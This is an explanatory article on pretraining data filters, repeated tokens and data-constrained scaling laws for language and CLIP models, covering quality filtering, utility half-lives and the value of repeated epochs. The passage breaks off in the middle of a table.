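# Token budgets, repeated data and the shrinking benefit of strict pretraining filters

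## Filters, unique tokens and epochs

Large language models learn most of what they know in pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict each next piece of text in a very large corpus. Most of the text comes from the web, and much of the web is spam, menus or filler, so developers filter it before training. Filtering raises the average quality of the text but leaves less of it. In a long training run, a developer with a small, well-filtered corpus has to show the model the same pages several times. If the run is long enough, a larger corpus of lower quality may be the better choice.

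Tokens are short strings of characters, often whole words and sometimes parts of words. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a study from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that one token corresponds to roughly 0.8 English words. A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters one batch of text at a time, so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next.

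The usual measure of progress is validation loss, the model's average prediction error on text held out of training. The error on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token, so lower is better. A model that is certain of the correct token scores 0, and one that assigns every token equal probability scores the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is about 10.8 in the experiments in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). Many studies also report scores on benchmarks, which are sets of test questions, but loss and benchmark scores do not always improve together.

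### How a web filter works

The raw material for most open datasets is Common Crawl, a public archive of more than 250 billion web pages. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) extracted the text from everything archived before 2023 and got 200 billion documents, or 240 trillion tokens. A collection like this, before any filtering, is called a pool. Their pool is the basis of DCLM, a benchmark in which researchers compete to pick the best training set while the models and training recipe stay fixed.

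Their own entry, DCLM-Baseline, is strictly filtered, and later studies rely on it heavily. It starts from the rules of RefinedWeb, an earlier web dataset. One rule drops documents that score below a threshold for looking like English. Another drops documents with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or short runs of words. A third requires at least two occurrences of common words such as "the" or "with". Mohri and colleagues ran these rules separately on a sample of the pool. The English rule kept 28.2% of the tokens, the repetition rule 45.3% and the common-word rule 50.4%. The full set of RefinedWeb rules kept 13%. Other developers' rules are about as strict. In *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, similar rules reduce 252.6 billion documents to 38.7 billion, about 15%.

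After applying the rules, Li and colleagues removed near-identical pages and scored the rest with a fastText classifier, a small, fast program for sorting text. They trained it on about 400,000 documents, half of them examples of good text and half a random sample of RefinedWeb-style text. The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5 (a collection of instructions with answers) and from popular posts on the Reddit forum ExplainLikeImFive, where people explain things in simple words. A document's score therefore measures how closely it resembles a helpful answer. They kept the top 10% by score, which left about 3.8 trillion tokens. The retention rate, the share of the pool's tokens that a filter keeps, was 1.6%. Mohri and colleagues measured 2.1% using the same code on their own sample.

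FineWeb-Edu, another strictly filtered dataset, keeps 1.3 trillion of the 15 trillion tokens in FineWeb, which is itself a filtered web corpus. A classifier selects the pages by scoring them for educational value.

The filter's threshold matters a good deal. Li and colleagues trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 138 billion tokens each and compared their average scores on 22 tasks, scaled so that random guessing gets 0 and a perfect score is 100. Keeping the top 10% of documents gave 41.0, the top 15% gave 39.8 and the top 20% gave 38.7.

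All of these are quality filters, which keep the documents that developers expect to make the model more capable. A safety filter uses the same methods to remove text that developers expect to give the model dangerous knowledge or bad behaviour, such as laboratory protocols for dangerous viruses. It can discard a far smaller share of the data, but it may remove pages that a quality filter rated among the best, such as an excellent virology paper. Its classifier also makes mistakes, and with a cautious threshold it will discard harmless biology along with the protocols.

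### Training length and the Chinchilla law

Write U for the unique tokens, the number of distinct training tokens left after filtering, and D for the training tokens, the total that the model reads, repeats included. The number of passes over the data, or epochs, is then

R = D/U

and R = 1 is a single pass. Some papers count only the extra passes, as Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, do, and write 0 where this notation has 1.

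A training run takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations (FLOP), where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens processed, including repeats. For each token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training program works out the correction. The tenth reading of a page therefore takes as much compute as the first.

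For a fixed C, a developer can have a large model that reads little or a small one that reads a lot. The standard guide to that choice is the Chinchilla scaling law, which Hoffmann and colleagues published in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of training. E is the loss that remains at any scale, because earlier words never fully determine the next one. A/N^α is the loss from too small a model, and B/D^β is the loss from too little text. Both shrink toward zero as N and D grow, at rates set by α and β. The constants come from experiment. According to *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens.

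Minimising L while holding 6ND constant gives the condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β. This means that at the best split of compute, making the model 1% larger lowers the loss as much as adding 1% more text. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives these exponents as about 0.45 and 0.55, close enough to equal that the rule of thumb is to double the text whenever the model doubles. The Chinchilla model had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 tokens per parameter, which has become the conventional ratio.

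The formula assumes that every token is new, so it predicts the same loss for one trillion tokens read twenty times as for 20 trillion read once, since D is the same in both cases. Lovelace and colleagues single this out as the formula's weakness for data-constrained runs, those whose compute could use more unique tokens than exist. The formula leaves out the excess loss, which is the extra validation loss from repeated tokens compared with the same number of fresh ones. Part of the excess loss comes from memorisation, which developers can limit with weight decay, a training setting that keeps the weights small. The formula also has no term for quality, so a better filter can only appear as different values of the constants.

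At 20 tokens per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters needs 20 trillion training tokens, and the run takes 6 × 10^12 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^26 operations. On DCLM-Baseline, R = 20/3.8, or about 5.3 epochs. The looser RefinedWeb version of the same pool holds 24 trillion tokens, according to *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), so a run on it would end before using every token once. The true R for DCLM-Baseline is probably higher. Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* that Li and colleagues removed duplicates only within separate chunks of the data. Many copies survive across chunks, so 3.8 trillion overstates U, and the RefinedWeb figure is too high for the same reason.

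Entrants to the DCLM benchmark had to repeat almost no data, even with strict filters. At each of its five scales, the pool is about 57 times the training budget, so a filter that keeps 1.6% still leaves nearly enough for a single pass. The finding that the top 10% beats the top 20% may therefore not carry over to the trillion-parameter run, where the pool is only 12 times the budget. Li and colleagues found that their ranking of datasets held up as models grew (correlations of 0.84 to 0.98 between the smaller scales and a 6.9-billion-parameter one), but they kept the ratio at about 57 throughout.

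### Token budgets and the stock of text

Developers now train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. As *Agentic Large Language Models* stresses, that ratio is optimal only for the training loss at a fixed training budget, and a smaller model trained for longer takes less compute to run. One of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the Institute of Foundation Models at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, has 32 billion parameters and was trained on 22 trillion tokens, about 680 per parameter. NVIDIA used 20 trillion text tokens for the model in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports 33 trillion for the larger of its two models. The NVIDIA and DeepSeek models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters on each token (55 billion of 550 billion, and 49 billion of 1.6 trillion), so their tokens per parameter depend on whether one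 counts all parameters or only the active ones. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 45 trillion tokens, but that corpus includes images.

No developer of this size relies on a single web dataset. Still, dividing the budgets by the datasets gives an idea of the shortage:

| Dataset | Tokens | Epochs in a 20-trillion-token run | Epochs in a 33-trillion-token run |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM pool, unfiltered | 240 trillion | 0.08 | 0.14 |
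| RefinedWeb, DCLM version | 24 trillion | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 5.3 | 8.7 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 15.4 | 25.4 |

Developers fill the gap with code, other languages and synthetic text generated by other models. About 10 trillion of the tokens in *K2-Horizon* are synthetic. The K2 team also scored 6.75 trillion tokens of web text with three classifiers and sorted the documents into five tiers by their highest score. Even with this generous rule, under one trillion tokens reached the top tier.

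The same team's choice of data mix suggests that small experiments can misjudge which mix will work best at scale. With 1.5-billion-parameter models, a mix heavy in instruction-style text scored best of three candidates (40.5 on an average of 13 benchmarks) and a web-heavy mix scored worst (36.6). When the team extrapolated to a model of about 31 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, the web-heavy mix came out ahead, 57.4 to 55.1. They chose the web-heavy mix and did not train the others at full size, so the reversal is a forecast.

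In revised estimates from 2024, Villalobos and colleagues put Common Crawl at 130 trillion tokens, the indexed web at 510 trillion and the whole web, including pages that search engines do not list, at 3,100 trillion. These estimates are very uncertain. Their interval for the indexed web runs from 130 to 2,100 trillion, and the DCLM count of 240 trillion for Common Crawl falls near the top of their range for that archive. They judge that developers can train on between 10% and 40% of deduplicated web text without a significant loss of performance. They then adjust upward because training on the same text several times can partly substitute for new text. Epoch AI summarises the result as an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion, and expects developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

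The 300 trillion already includes an allowance for repetition, so it is not a value of U. Epoch AI says repetition raised the estimate by a factor of two to five, which implies roughly 60 to 150 trillion unique usable tokens. That is still more than any of the budgets above. On these estimates, a 2026 training run is short of text mainly when its developer insists on a strict filter or cannot obtain much of the web beyond Common Crawl.

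### Safety filters and the alignment tax

The alignment tax is the capability that developers give up by making a model safer; it is negative if the model also becomes more capable. Some studies of safety filtering report no tax, or even a negative one. But these studies had plenty of text, so a new page could replace each one the filter removed. In a five-epoch run, the replacement is another pass over a page the model has already trained on, and repeated tokens eventually lose their value. Quality filters have the same problem. Mohri and colleagues found that using no filter at all worked best once the model and the run were large enough. So there should be an amount of training beyond which a looser filter outperforms a stricter one. Where is that point, and would a safety filter that doesn't reduce capability in a small experiment reduce it in a run that is short of text?

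## Image-text models: a filter that wins early and loses late

The first clear evidence that unfiltered data can overtake strictly filtered data came from models trained on captioned images. In *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained such models on both kinds of web data and found that the strict filter lost its lead as the runs got longer. They call the underlying problem the quality-quantity tradeoff. Good data is scarce and each repeat of it teaches the model less, so at some point a fresh example of lower quality teaches it more. They also derived a law that predicts how strictly to filter for a given training budget.

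### What a CLIP model learns

The models are versions of CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learns from images paired with text from the web, 400 million pairs in the original. One encoder turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a second encoder does the same for each text. Contrastive training pulls the embeddings of an image and its own caption together and pushes those of mismatched images and captions apart. As *Generative Models* (2026) describes, the program compares every image in a batch of m pairs with every caption, which gives an m × m table of scores where only the m true pairs should score high.

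A trained CLIP model can sort images into classes without seeing labelled examples. The user writes a caption for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. Its zero-shot accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly this way.

The same similarity score can serve as a quality filter, since a low score probably means a bad caption. LAION, a public image-text dataset, contains only pairs that scored above 0.28 on OpenAI's CLIP, about 10% of those crawled.

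### A lead of 7.5 points that disappears

Goyal and colleagues took their pool of 128 million pairs from *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for choosing image-text training sets and the forerunner of DCLM. At this scale the benchmark fixes the budget at 128 million samples seen, including repeats, so it compares filters at a single ratio of budget to pool, as DCLM does. Goyal and colleagues varied the budget, training for 32, 64, 128 and 640 million samples. They scored the models on 18 of the benchmark's 38 tasks, leaving out those where models of this size do no better than chance. Sixteen of the 18 involve classifying images, and the other two matching images with captions.

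The first comparison was between LAION's rule and no filter, though the DataComp organisers had already removed explicit images from the "unfiltered" pool. The rule leaves about 12.8 million pairs, so at 128 million samples the filtered model has made ten passes over its data and the unfiltered model has made one. At that point the filtered model is ahead by 7.5 points of average accuracy. Its accuracy then levels off while the unfiltered model's keeps rising, and beyond about 450 million samples the unfiltered pool gives the better model. By then the filtered model has trained on each pair 35 times, compared with 3.5 times for the unfiltered model.

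At 450 million samples, using no filter beats keeping 10%, but another cut could be better still. To look for the best cut, Goyal and colleagues ranked the pool and trained on the top 10%, 20%, 30% or 40%. They did this with two rankings, the plain CLIP score and T-MARS, which masks any writing in the image before computing the score. Without the mask, a picture of the caption's words gets a high score even if it shows nothing else.

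When T-MARS is the filter, keeping the top 10% of the data gives the best accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-classification test, up to about 100 million samples. The top 20% is best from there to about 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. These switching points come from fitted curves, but the training runs confirm that the top 10% is ahead at 32 million samples and the top 30% at 640 million. When the CLIP score is the filter, the top 40% goes from worst at 32 million samples to best at 640 million.

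The best fraction of the data to keep also depends on the test. *Filter Like You Test* (2025) filters a DataComp pool of about 119 million image-text pairs. Training on the top 10% gives higher ImageNet accuracy than training on the top 20%, but lower average accuracy across tasks. A developer who chooses a filter using one narrow test could therefore pick one that is too strict for general use.

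### The value of the next sample

The law starts from an ordinary scaling curve for a model of fixed size:

y = a·n^b + d

Here y is the error after n samples, d is the error that remains however long training lasts, and a and b are constants. The exponent b is negative, and the error falls faster when b is larger in magnitude. In the Chinchilla law, E corresponds to d and −β to b, but here y is usually the share of images the model gets wrong.

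Differentiating gives the value of one more sample:

dy/dn = a·b·n^(b−1) = b·(y − d)/n

Goyal and colleagues leave out d at this step and write b·y/n. With or without d, the next sample helps less as n grows, and its quality affects its value only through b. At a given moment in a run, the current error and the number of samples seen are the same whichever pair the model reads next, so two candidates can be compared by their values of b alone, which Goyal and colleagues call their utility.

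They then assume that utility decays with repetition the way a radioactive substance does, halving after every τ repeats. On pass k the exponent is

b_k = b·(1/2)^((k−1)/τ)

so the first pass has the full b. The constant τ is the utility half-life.

To get the error after several passes over U unique pairs, hold b_k constant within each pass and integrate. Between the end of pass k−1 and the end of pass k, n grows from (k−1)U to kU, and the error above d shrinks by the factor (k/(k−1))^(b_k). Multiplying the factors gives

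y_k = a·U^b · (2/1)^(b_2) · (3/2)^(b_3) · … · (k/(k−1))^(b_k) + d

If τ were infinite, every b_k would equal b, the product would simplify to a·(kU)^b, and repeated data would be as useful as new data.

### Fitting the half-life

To estimate the constants, Goyal and colleagues split the top 40% of the pool into four buckets of 12.8 million pairs each and trained on each bucket separately for up to ten passes. The table gives their fits for ImageNet error with the T-MARS ranking. The last column follows from the formula for b_k.

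| Bucket | b | τ | Pass on which the top bucket becomes worth less than a first reading of this one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | −0.18 | 4.36 | |
| 10–20% | −0.15 | 4.27 | third |
| 20–30% | −0.12 | 3.00 | fourth |
| 30–40% | −0.10 | 1.55 | fifth |

The best bucket's utility falls to the worst bucket's fresh value when 0.18·(1/2)^(r/τ) = 0.10, where r is the number of repeats. Solving for r gives τ·log2(1.8), or about 0.85τ, which is 3.7 repeats when τ = 4.36. The best bucket still has a utility of 0.112 on the fourth pass, but only 0.095 on the fifth. From the fifth pass on, a model would gain more from a fresh pair that a 30% filter had thrown away than from repeating a pair in the best bucket.

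The formula also limits the benefit of repetition. A second pass over the top bucket cuts the error above d by 10.1%, compared with 11.7% for the same number of fresh pairs of equal quality. The tenth pass cuts it by 0.5%, compared with 1.9% for fresh pairs. Ten passes reduce the error as much as about 4.2 buckets of fresh data, and unlimited passes would match only about 4.6.

In the fits by Goyal and colleagues, the top bucket has the longest half-life, while the 30–40% bucket loses half its value in about a pass and a half. They interpret this half-life, τ, as a measure of diversity, with the worse buckets being less varied. High-quality data still "rapidly loses its utility when repeated", as they put it, because a strict filter leaves so little of it that the model has to read it many more times.

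How long a strict filter stays ahead also depends on how well it separates good pairs from mediocre ones. With plain CLIP scores, the top 10% has b = −0.14, slightly worse than the −0.15 of the bucket below it, and the 30–40% bucket is close behind at −0.12. The top bucket has a half-life of 3.55, so after only 0.8 repeats its value falls to that of a fresh pair from the 30–40% bucket, which leaves little reason to repeat the top pairs.

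These constants are fairly uncertain. The code for *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* fits each curve to five measurements, taken after two, four, six, eight and ten passes. Many combinations of constants fit about equally well, so standard optimisation software gave unstable answers, and Goyal and colleagues searched a grid of values instead. The constants also depend on the choice of test. Fitting to the average of all 18 tasks raises the top bucket's half-life to 4.91 and weakens the worst bucket's b to −0.08, which moves the break-even from 3.7 repeats to 5.7.

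### Combining buckets

A developer who keeps the top 20% trains on a mixture of two buckets. Training a model on every mixture would take a lot of compute, so Goyal and colleagues predict each mixture's result from the fits for the individual buckets.

Suppose the model has seen n samples and then reads one more from each of two buckets. The first sample multiplies the error above d by (1 + 1/n)^(b1), and the second multiplies it by almost exactly (1 + 1/n)^(b2). Two samples from a uniform dataset would multiply it by (1 + 2/n)^b. For large n, the results agree when b = (b1 + b2)/2. For p buckets of equal size, the utility of the mixture on any pass is the average of the buckets' utilities on that pass, each reduced by its own decay.

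We can use their fits to check the averaging without a theory of repetition. They also trained on a random quarter of the top 40%, which is the same size as one bucket but mixes all four. The fitted b for that sample is −0.14, compared with an average of −0.1375 across the four separate buckets.

In the other half of the theorem, merging p buckets into one pool multiplies each bucket's half-life, τ, by p. This is because in contrastive training the model learns from a pair partly by comparing it with other pairs. A pool of U pairs allows U² comparisons between an image and a caption. One pass in batches of m covers only about U·m of them, so the model needs U/m passes to cover them all. If utility decays as the model uses up comparisons, the half-life in passes should grow in proportion to U. Goyal and colleagues tested this by letting τ grow as an unknown power of p, and the best-fitting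 power was 1.

The half-life therefore rises from 4.36 passes to 8.72 for the same pairs when they are part of the top 20%, and each of those passes is twice as long. The utility of the top bucket halves after the model has seen 56 million samples when the bucket is used alone, and after 223 million when it is part of the larger pool. A looser filter helps because the model repeats each pair less often and each repeat reduces the pair's utility by less.

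The usual repetition laws for language models instead keep b fixed and count a repeated sample as a fraction of a fresh one. Goyal and colleagues rejected this approach for mixtures because, if the buckets lose value at different rates, the mixture's b becomes a weighted average whose weights change from pass to pass, which contradicts the assumption that b is fixed.

### How well the law predicts

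The predicted curves for the mixtures lie close to the measured errors, including at 640 million samples, where a model trained on the top 10% has made 50 passes over its data, though the bucket fits stop at ten passes.

The switching points are less certain than the curves. With the constants from the table, the released code puts the switch from the top 10% to the top 20% at about 50 million samples, and the next switch, to the top 30%, at about 440 million. Goyal and colleagues give 100 million and 350 million. Rounding can shift a crossing this far because the curves are nearly parallel there. At 350 million samples, the predicted errors for the top 20% and top 30% differ by about half a percentage point, so a developer who picks the neighbouring cut loses little accuracy. At 640 million samples, though, the same calculation gives an error of about 0.71 for the top 10% and 0.60 for the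 top 30%.

Goyal and colleagues also applied the law to much larger CLIP models that other researchers had trained. Those models used pools of 80 million, 400 million and 2 billion pairs, with training runs of up to 34 billion samples. An earlier scaling law without a repetition term fit the small pools badly, whereas theirs predicts the errors accurately. This supports the decay formula at large scale, but it is weaker evidence about the choice of filter because the comparison does not involve mixing buckets of different quality.

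A ranking can also be used to decide how often each pair is sampled. In *Filter Like You Test*, sampling pairs by score, with a penalty for picking the same pair again, beats a fixed threshold. This fits the falling utility of repeated pairs. If the third reading of an excellent pair is less useful than the first reading of a good one, the training set should contain both, with more copies of the excellent pair.

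### From captioned images to text

A language model's loss does not compare one document with the others in the batch, so the argument from U² comparisons does not apply. Goyal and colleagues expect that merging pools may have little effect on the decay rate in language modelling. If merging left the decay rate unchanged, doubling the pool would double the number of tokens a model can read before utility halves, whereas the corresponding number for CLIP quadruples. For this reason, a looser filter should help a language model less than it helps CLIP.

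The pair argument also implies that the CLIP crossing point depends on the size of the pool. With a pool ten times larger and of the same quality, the top bucket's half-life would be 43.6 passes, and it would break even with the worst bucket after 37 repeats instead of 3.7. Goyal and colleagues note that LAION's rule might then keep its lead for far more than 40 passes. The figure of 35 passes therefore applies to a pool of 128 million pairs and is not a general limit, even for CLIP models.

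The two kinds of training also differ in what a filter removes. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) points out that a CLIP filter and CLIP training both aim for a close match between image and caption, so the filter removes the pairs that conflict most with what the model is learning. *Understanding the Gain from Data Filtering in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) proves that filtering helps in a simplified setting where only a fraction η of the pairs is good and the rest are randomly corrupted. Without a filter, the error grows as 1/η as good data becomes rarer. With a filter, it grows as 1/√η while good data is common and does not depend on η once good data is scarce. The late win for the unfiltered pool suggests that many of the pairs LAION's rule rejects are weak matches that a model can still learn from, not corrupted ones. A web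 page that fails a quality filter has no paired caption that could mismatch it, and a language model can still learn from predicting its words. That would favour looser filters for text, the opposite of what the missing comparisons would favour.

CLIP models also train for more passes over their data. Goyal and colleagues put CLIP training at up to 30 to 40 passes even on the largest datasets, while language models at the time rarely went beyond three or four. In the CLIP experiments, a 10% filter was still well ahead of no filter at ten passes. Fang and colleagues found similarly for text that ten passes over strictly filtered data can beat one pass over a pool ten times larger. Loosening the CLIP filter only from the top 10% to the top 20% became worthwhile sooner, after about eight passes over the top bucket by the published figure and about four by the recalculated one.

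All the filtering experiments used one model size. Mohri and colleagues call this the closest earlier work to their own, but object that it leaves out how the effect changes with the number of parameters. The batch size also stayed at 4,096 throughout, although the comparison argument implies that a larger batch would use up the data in fewer passes. Goyal and colleagues list the fixed batch size among their limitations, and they don't know whether b and τ would stay the same for a pool 100 times larger. In the published version, they add that the starting equation, dy/dn = b·y/n, is an assumption. A developer who wanted to use small fits to set the threshold for a pool as large as DCLM's would first have to show that b and τ stay the same at that scale.

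## What a repeated token is worth to a language model

*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues, 2023) estimates the value of a repeated token as a fraction of a fresh one's, using more than 400 training runs on subsets of C4, a filtered web corpus. The models had between 10 million and 9 billion parameters. Each run repeated its whole subset, for up to 1,500 passes.

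### Repeats as discounted fresh text

Their formula keeps the Chinchilla law but replaces D with a smaller number, the effective data D′:

D′ = U + U·r·(1 − e^(−(R−1)/r))

The constant r is about 15, so each extra pass adds about 94% as much as the pass before it. Four epochs over U tokens count as 3.7U fresh tokens, sixteen epochs count as 10.5U, and no amount of repetition can count as more than 16U. The formula discounts parameters in the same way once a model is larger than U tokens would normally justify.

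In the best-known result from these runs, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four epochs on 44 billion tokens had a final validation loss only 0.5% higher than the same model trained for one epoch on 178 billion tokens. This suggests that repeated text is nearly as good as new text for up to about four epochs.

The formula cannot describe a loss that rises with heavier repetition, because D′ never falls as R grows. Some of the runs by Muennighoff and colleagues did get worse partway through because the models overfitted, learning details of their training text that didn't help them predict other text. For models trained for 44 epochs, the formula gave a final loss that was far too low. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that it leaves out this kind of harm, and expected that suitable limits on memorisation could prevent it. They also left most of the overfitting runs out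 of the fit, as Kim, Kotha and colleagues point out in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025).

### A separate penalty for overfitting

Lovelace and colleagues count repeated tokens in full and then add a cost for the repetition:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + P·(R − 1)·N/U

A repeat now lowers the third term by increasing D, but it also raises the last term, which is zero for a single pass. This penalty is larger when the model has more parameters for each unique token, because such a model can memorise more of its training data.

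To test the formula, they trained models of 15 million to 1 billion parameters on 50 million to 6 billion unique tokens of FineWeb, for up to 16 epochs. They fitted the first three terms to the single-epoch runs, froze those constants and then fitted P to the repeated runs, which gave 0.023. With this one extra constant, the formula explains 95% of the variation in loss among the repeated runs, compared with 58% for effective data. A version with four extra constants explains 99%. In that version the penalty grows as (R − 1)^1.68, so each further pass adds a larger penalty than the one before. For a model of 250 million parameters trained on 200 million tokens for eight epochs, the penalty is about 0.20 in the one-constant version and 0.135 in the four-constant version.

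A formula that fits old runs well can still lead to poor choices for new ones. Lovelace and colleagues therefore fixed the number of unique tokens and the compute, used each formula to choose the best model size and epoch count, and trained those models. The results below are for 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10^19 operations. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.

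| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as fresh | 700 million | 10 | 20.44 |
| Effective data and parameters | 950 million | 7 | 19.34 |
| Added penalty, four constants | 2.2 billion | 3 | 17.73 |

The penalty formula also did better in the other two comparisons, one of them narrowly (18.48 against 18.65). The test may slightly favour large models because every model had the same learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters. When Kim and colleagues tuned the rate for each size, the best rate for models of up to 300 million parameters was three times that for larger ones.

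This advice contradicts Muennighoff and colleagues, who recommended using extra compute to increase epochs somewhat faster than parameters. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants in the underlying Chinchilla law. Muennighoff and colleagues' 2023 study took its constants from other researchers' runs, and those constants explain only 71% of the variation in the study's own single-epoch results. Constants fitted to those results explain 99%. With the fitted constants, the discount on excess parameters practically disappears, and the effective-data formula also favours larger models and fewer epochs.

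A second sweep, on the strictly filtered part of FineWeb called FineWeb-Edu, gives a P of 0.0218, about 5% below the FineWeb value. A strict filter therefore does not seem to change how quickly web text loses value when repeated. It makes repetition more harmful by lowering U, which increases both the number of passes and the number of parameters per unique token. In the CLIP experiments, by contrast, the best bucket kept its value for almost three times as many passes as the worst.

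Stronger weight decay reduces the penalty much more than a change of corpus does. Raising it from the standard 0.1 to 1.0 cuts P by about 70%, to 0.0071, and raising it to 3.0 cuts P to 0.0008. But the fitted floor E rises from 1.84 to 2.05 and then to 2.79, so strong weight decay makes a single-epoch model worse. With 250 million unique tokens, a setting of 1.0 becomes better than the standard one at about 3 × 10^18 operations. At 10^19 operations, it gives a perplexity of 20.3, compared with 23.1 for the standard setting. A developer comparing a strict filter with a loose one should therefore tune weight decay separately for each, because otherwise the weight decay setting may determine which filter looks better.

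### Measuring the value directly

Both formulas estimate the value of a repeat from a curve fitted to many runs. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) instead compares each repeated run with two single-epoch runs of the same model size. The first uses the same U tokens once, which shows how much the extra passes helped. The second uses D fresh tokens and the same compute, which shows how much worse the model does with repeated tokens than with fresh ones.

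To express the gain in tokens, they find the number of fresh tokens, U_eq, that would give the same loss in a single pass. The value of a repeated token is then

η = (U_eq − U)/(D − U)

If η is 1, repeats are as good as fresh text, and if it is 0 they are worthless. For example, a model of about 59 million parameters that read 25 billion tokens twice did as well as it would have on 46.2 billion fresh tokens. The 25 billion repeated tokens were therefore worth 21.2 billion fresh ones, so η was 0.85. Because η is an average over all repeats, the final pass in a long run is worth less per token than η.

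The main experiment covers five model sizes from 23 to 361 million parameters, budgets of 5 to 300 tokens per parameter, and 1 to 16 epochs. The text is the Common Crawl part of SlimPajama, a cleaned and deduplicated corpus. At every budget, a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as fresh text. After eight epochs, η was about 0.65 at 300 tokens per parameter, but zero or below at 5 tokens per parameter.

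The excess loss follows a simple rule:

ΔL = 0.0203·z^1.07, with z = (R − 1)N/U

The ratio z is the same as in the penalty from Lovelace and colleagues. Here N includes the embeddings (the table of numbers that represents each token in the vocabulary), although Chai and Xiong leave them out when they count tokens per parameter. ΔL is measured in bits per byte of text rather than per token. Models like these have a total loss of around 1 bit per byte, so a ΔL of 0.01 is an excess of about 1%.

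Since U = D/R, z also equals R(R − 1) divided by the tokens per parameter. For a fixed budget, the cost therefore grows roughly with the square of the number of epochs. The rule gives these excess losses, in bits per byte, for a model large enough that its embeddings hardly matter:

| Epochs | 20 tokens per parameter | 300 tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| 4 | 0.012 | 0.0006 |
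| 8 | 0.061 | 0.003 |
| 16 | 0.29 | 0.016 |

The figure for four epochs at 20 tokens per parameter agrees with the earlier finding that four epochs are nearly as good as fresh text. The repeated tokens can still be worth much less than fresh ones, because loss falls so slowly with more data that a small difference in loss can correspond to a large difference in tokens. In the single-epoch fit by Chai and Xiong, β is 0.188, so removing a quarter of the fresh tokens raises the data term of the loss by less than 6%.

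They call the number of epochs at which η falls to one half the critical epoch count:

R_c ≈ 2.7·(D/N)^0.24

The formula gives 5.5 epochs at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300. The measured values are 4.0 to 5.3 for budgets of up to 20 and 10.0 to 11.8 at 300, so the formula slightly overestimates the count for short runs. Model size makes almost no difference. The count rises with the budget because a longer run has more unique text per parameter for the same number of epochs, which reduces the harm from a repeat faster than it reduces the benefit of fresh text.

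Qin and colleagues (2026) concluded that repeats become less valuable as tokens per parameter rise, which conflicts with the finding that longer training makes them more valuable. They inferred this from a fitted law, and Chai and Xiong show that this method is unreliable when the loss curve is flat, because an error of a few thousandths of a bit per byte then greatly changes the inferred number of tokens. Qin and colleagues also tuned weight decay up to 1.6, while Chai and Xiong used none, so the fitting method may not explain the whole conflict.

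The measured runs also rule out every formula that treats repeats as discounted fresh text. Under such a formula, repeats can at worst add nothing, leaving the model no worse than after a single pass over U. In Chai and Xiong's data, 80 repeated runs can be compared with a single-epoch run on the same U, and 21 of them finished worse, which no value of r could reproduce.

For the trillion-parameter example, with 20 trillion training tokens, these results suggest that DCLM-Baseline is worth far fewer fresh tokens than the 2023 formula predicts. With r = 15, the repeats in its 5.3 epochs would keep 87% of their value, and the corpus would be worth about 17.9 trillion fresh tokens. If η is about one half, as the direct measurements suggest for that many epochs, it would be worth only about 12 trillion. Training on FineWeb-Edu alone would take 15.4 epochs, and in the main experiment, every 16-epoch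 run at 20 or fewer tokens per parameter finished worse than a single pass over the same text. Both estimates extrapolate from models of at most 361 million parameters to one almost 3,000 times larger, and they assume no weight decay.

Two runs with the same N, U and R can still end with different losses. The loss was up to 0.46 bits per byte higher when the model read each portion of the data several times in a row instead of cycling through the whole corpus. The kind of text matters too. Chai and Xiong trained a small model separately on each of seven sources and found that repetition did more harm on the more predictable ones. By the sixteenth epoch, the loss on GitHub code was 0.16 above its minimum, while the loss on books had not risen. The similar penalties for FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu may therefore reflect how alike the two corpora are, and a filter that changes the mix of code and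 prose could change how much harm repetition does.

### Do larger models tolerate less repetition?

Studies have given different answers, largely because they held different things constant while the model grew. In the rule for excess loss, model size matters only through z = (R − 1)N/U. If U stays the same, z grows with N. If U grows in proportion to N, it barely changes. Chai and Xiong checked this with three further sets of runs:

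| Held constant | What happens to z as the model grows | Result |
|---|---|---|
| U, at 1 billion tokens | Rises with N | The best number of epochs falls from 15.3 at 127 million parameters to 3.6 at 2 billion |
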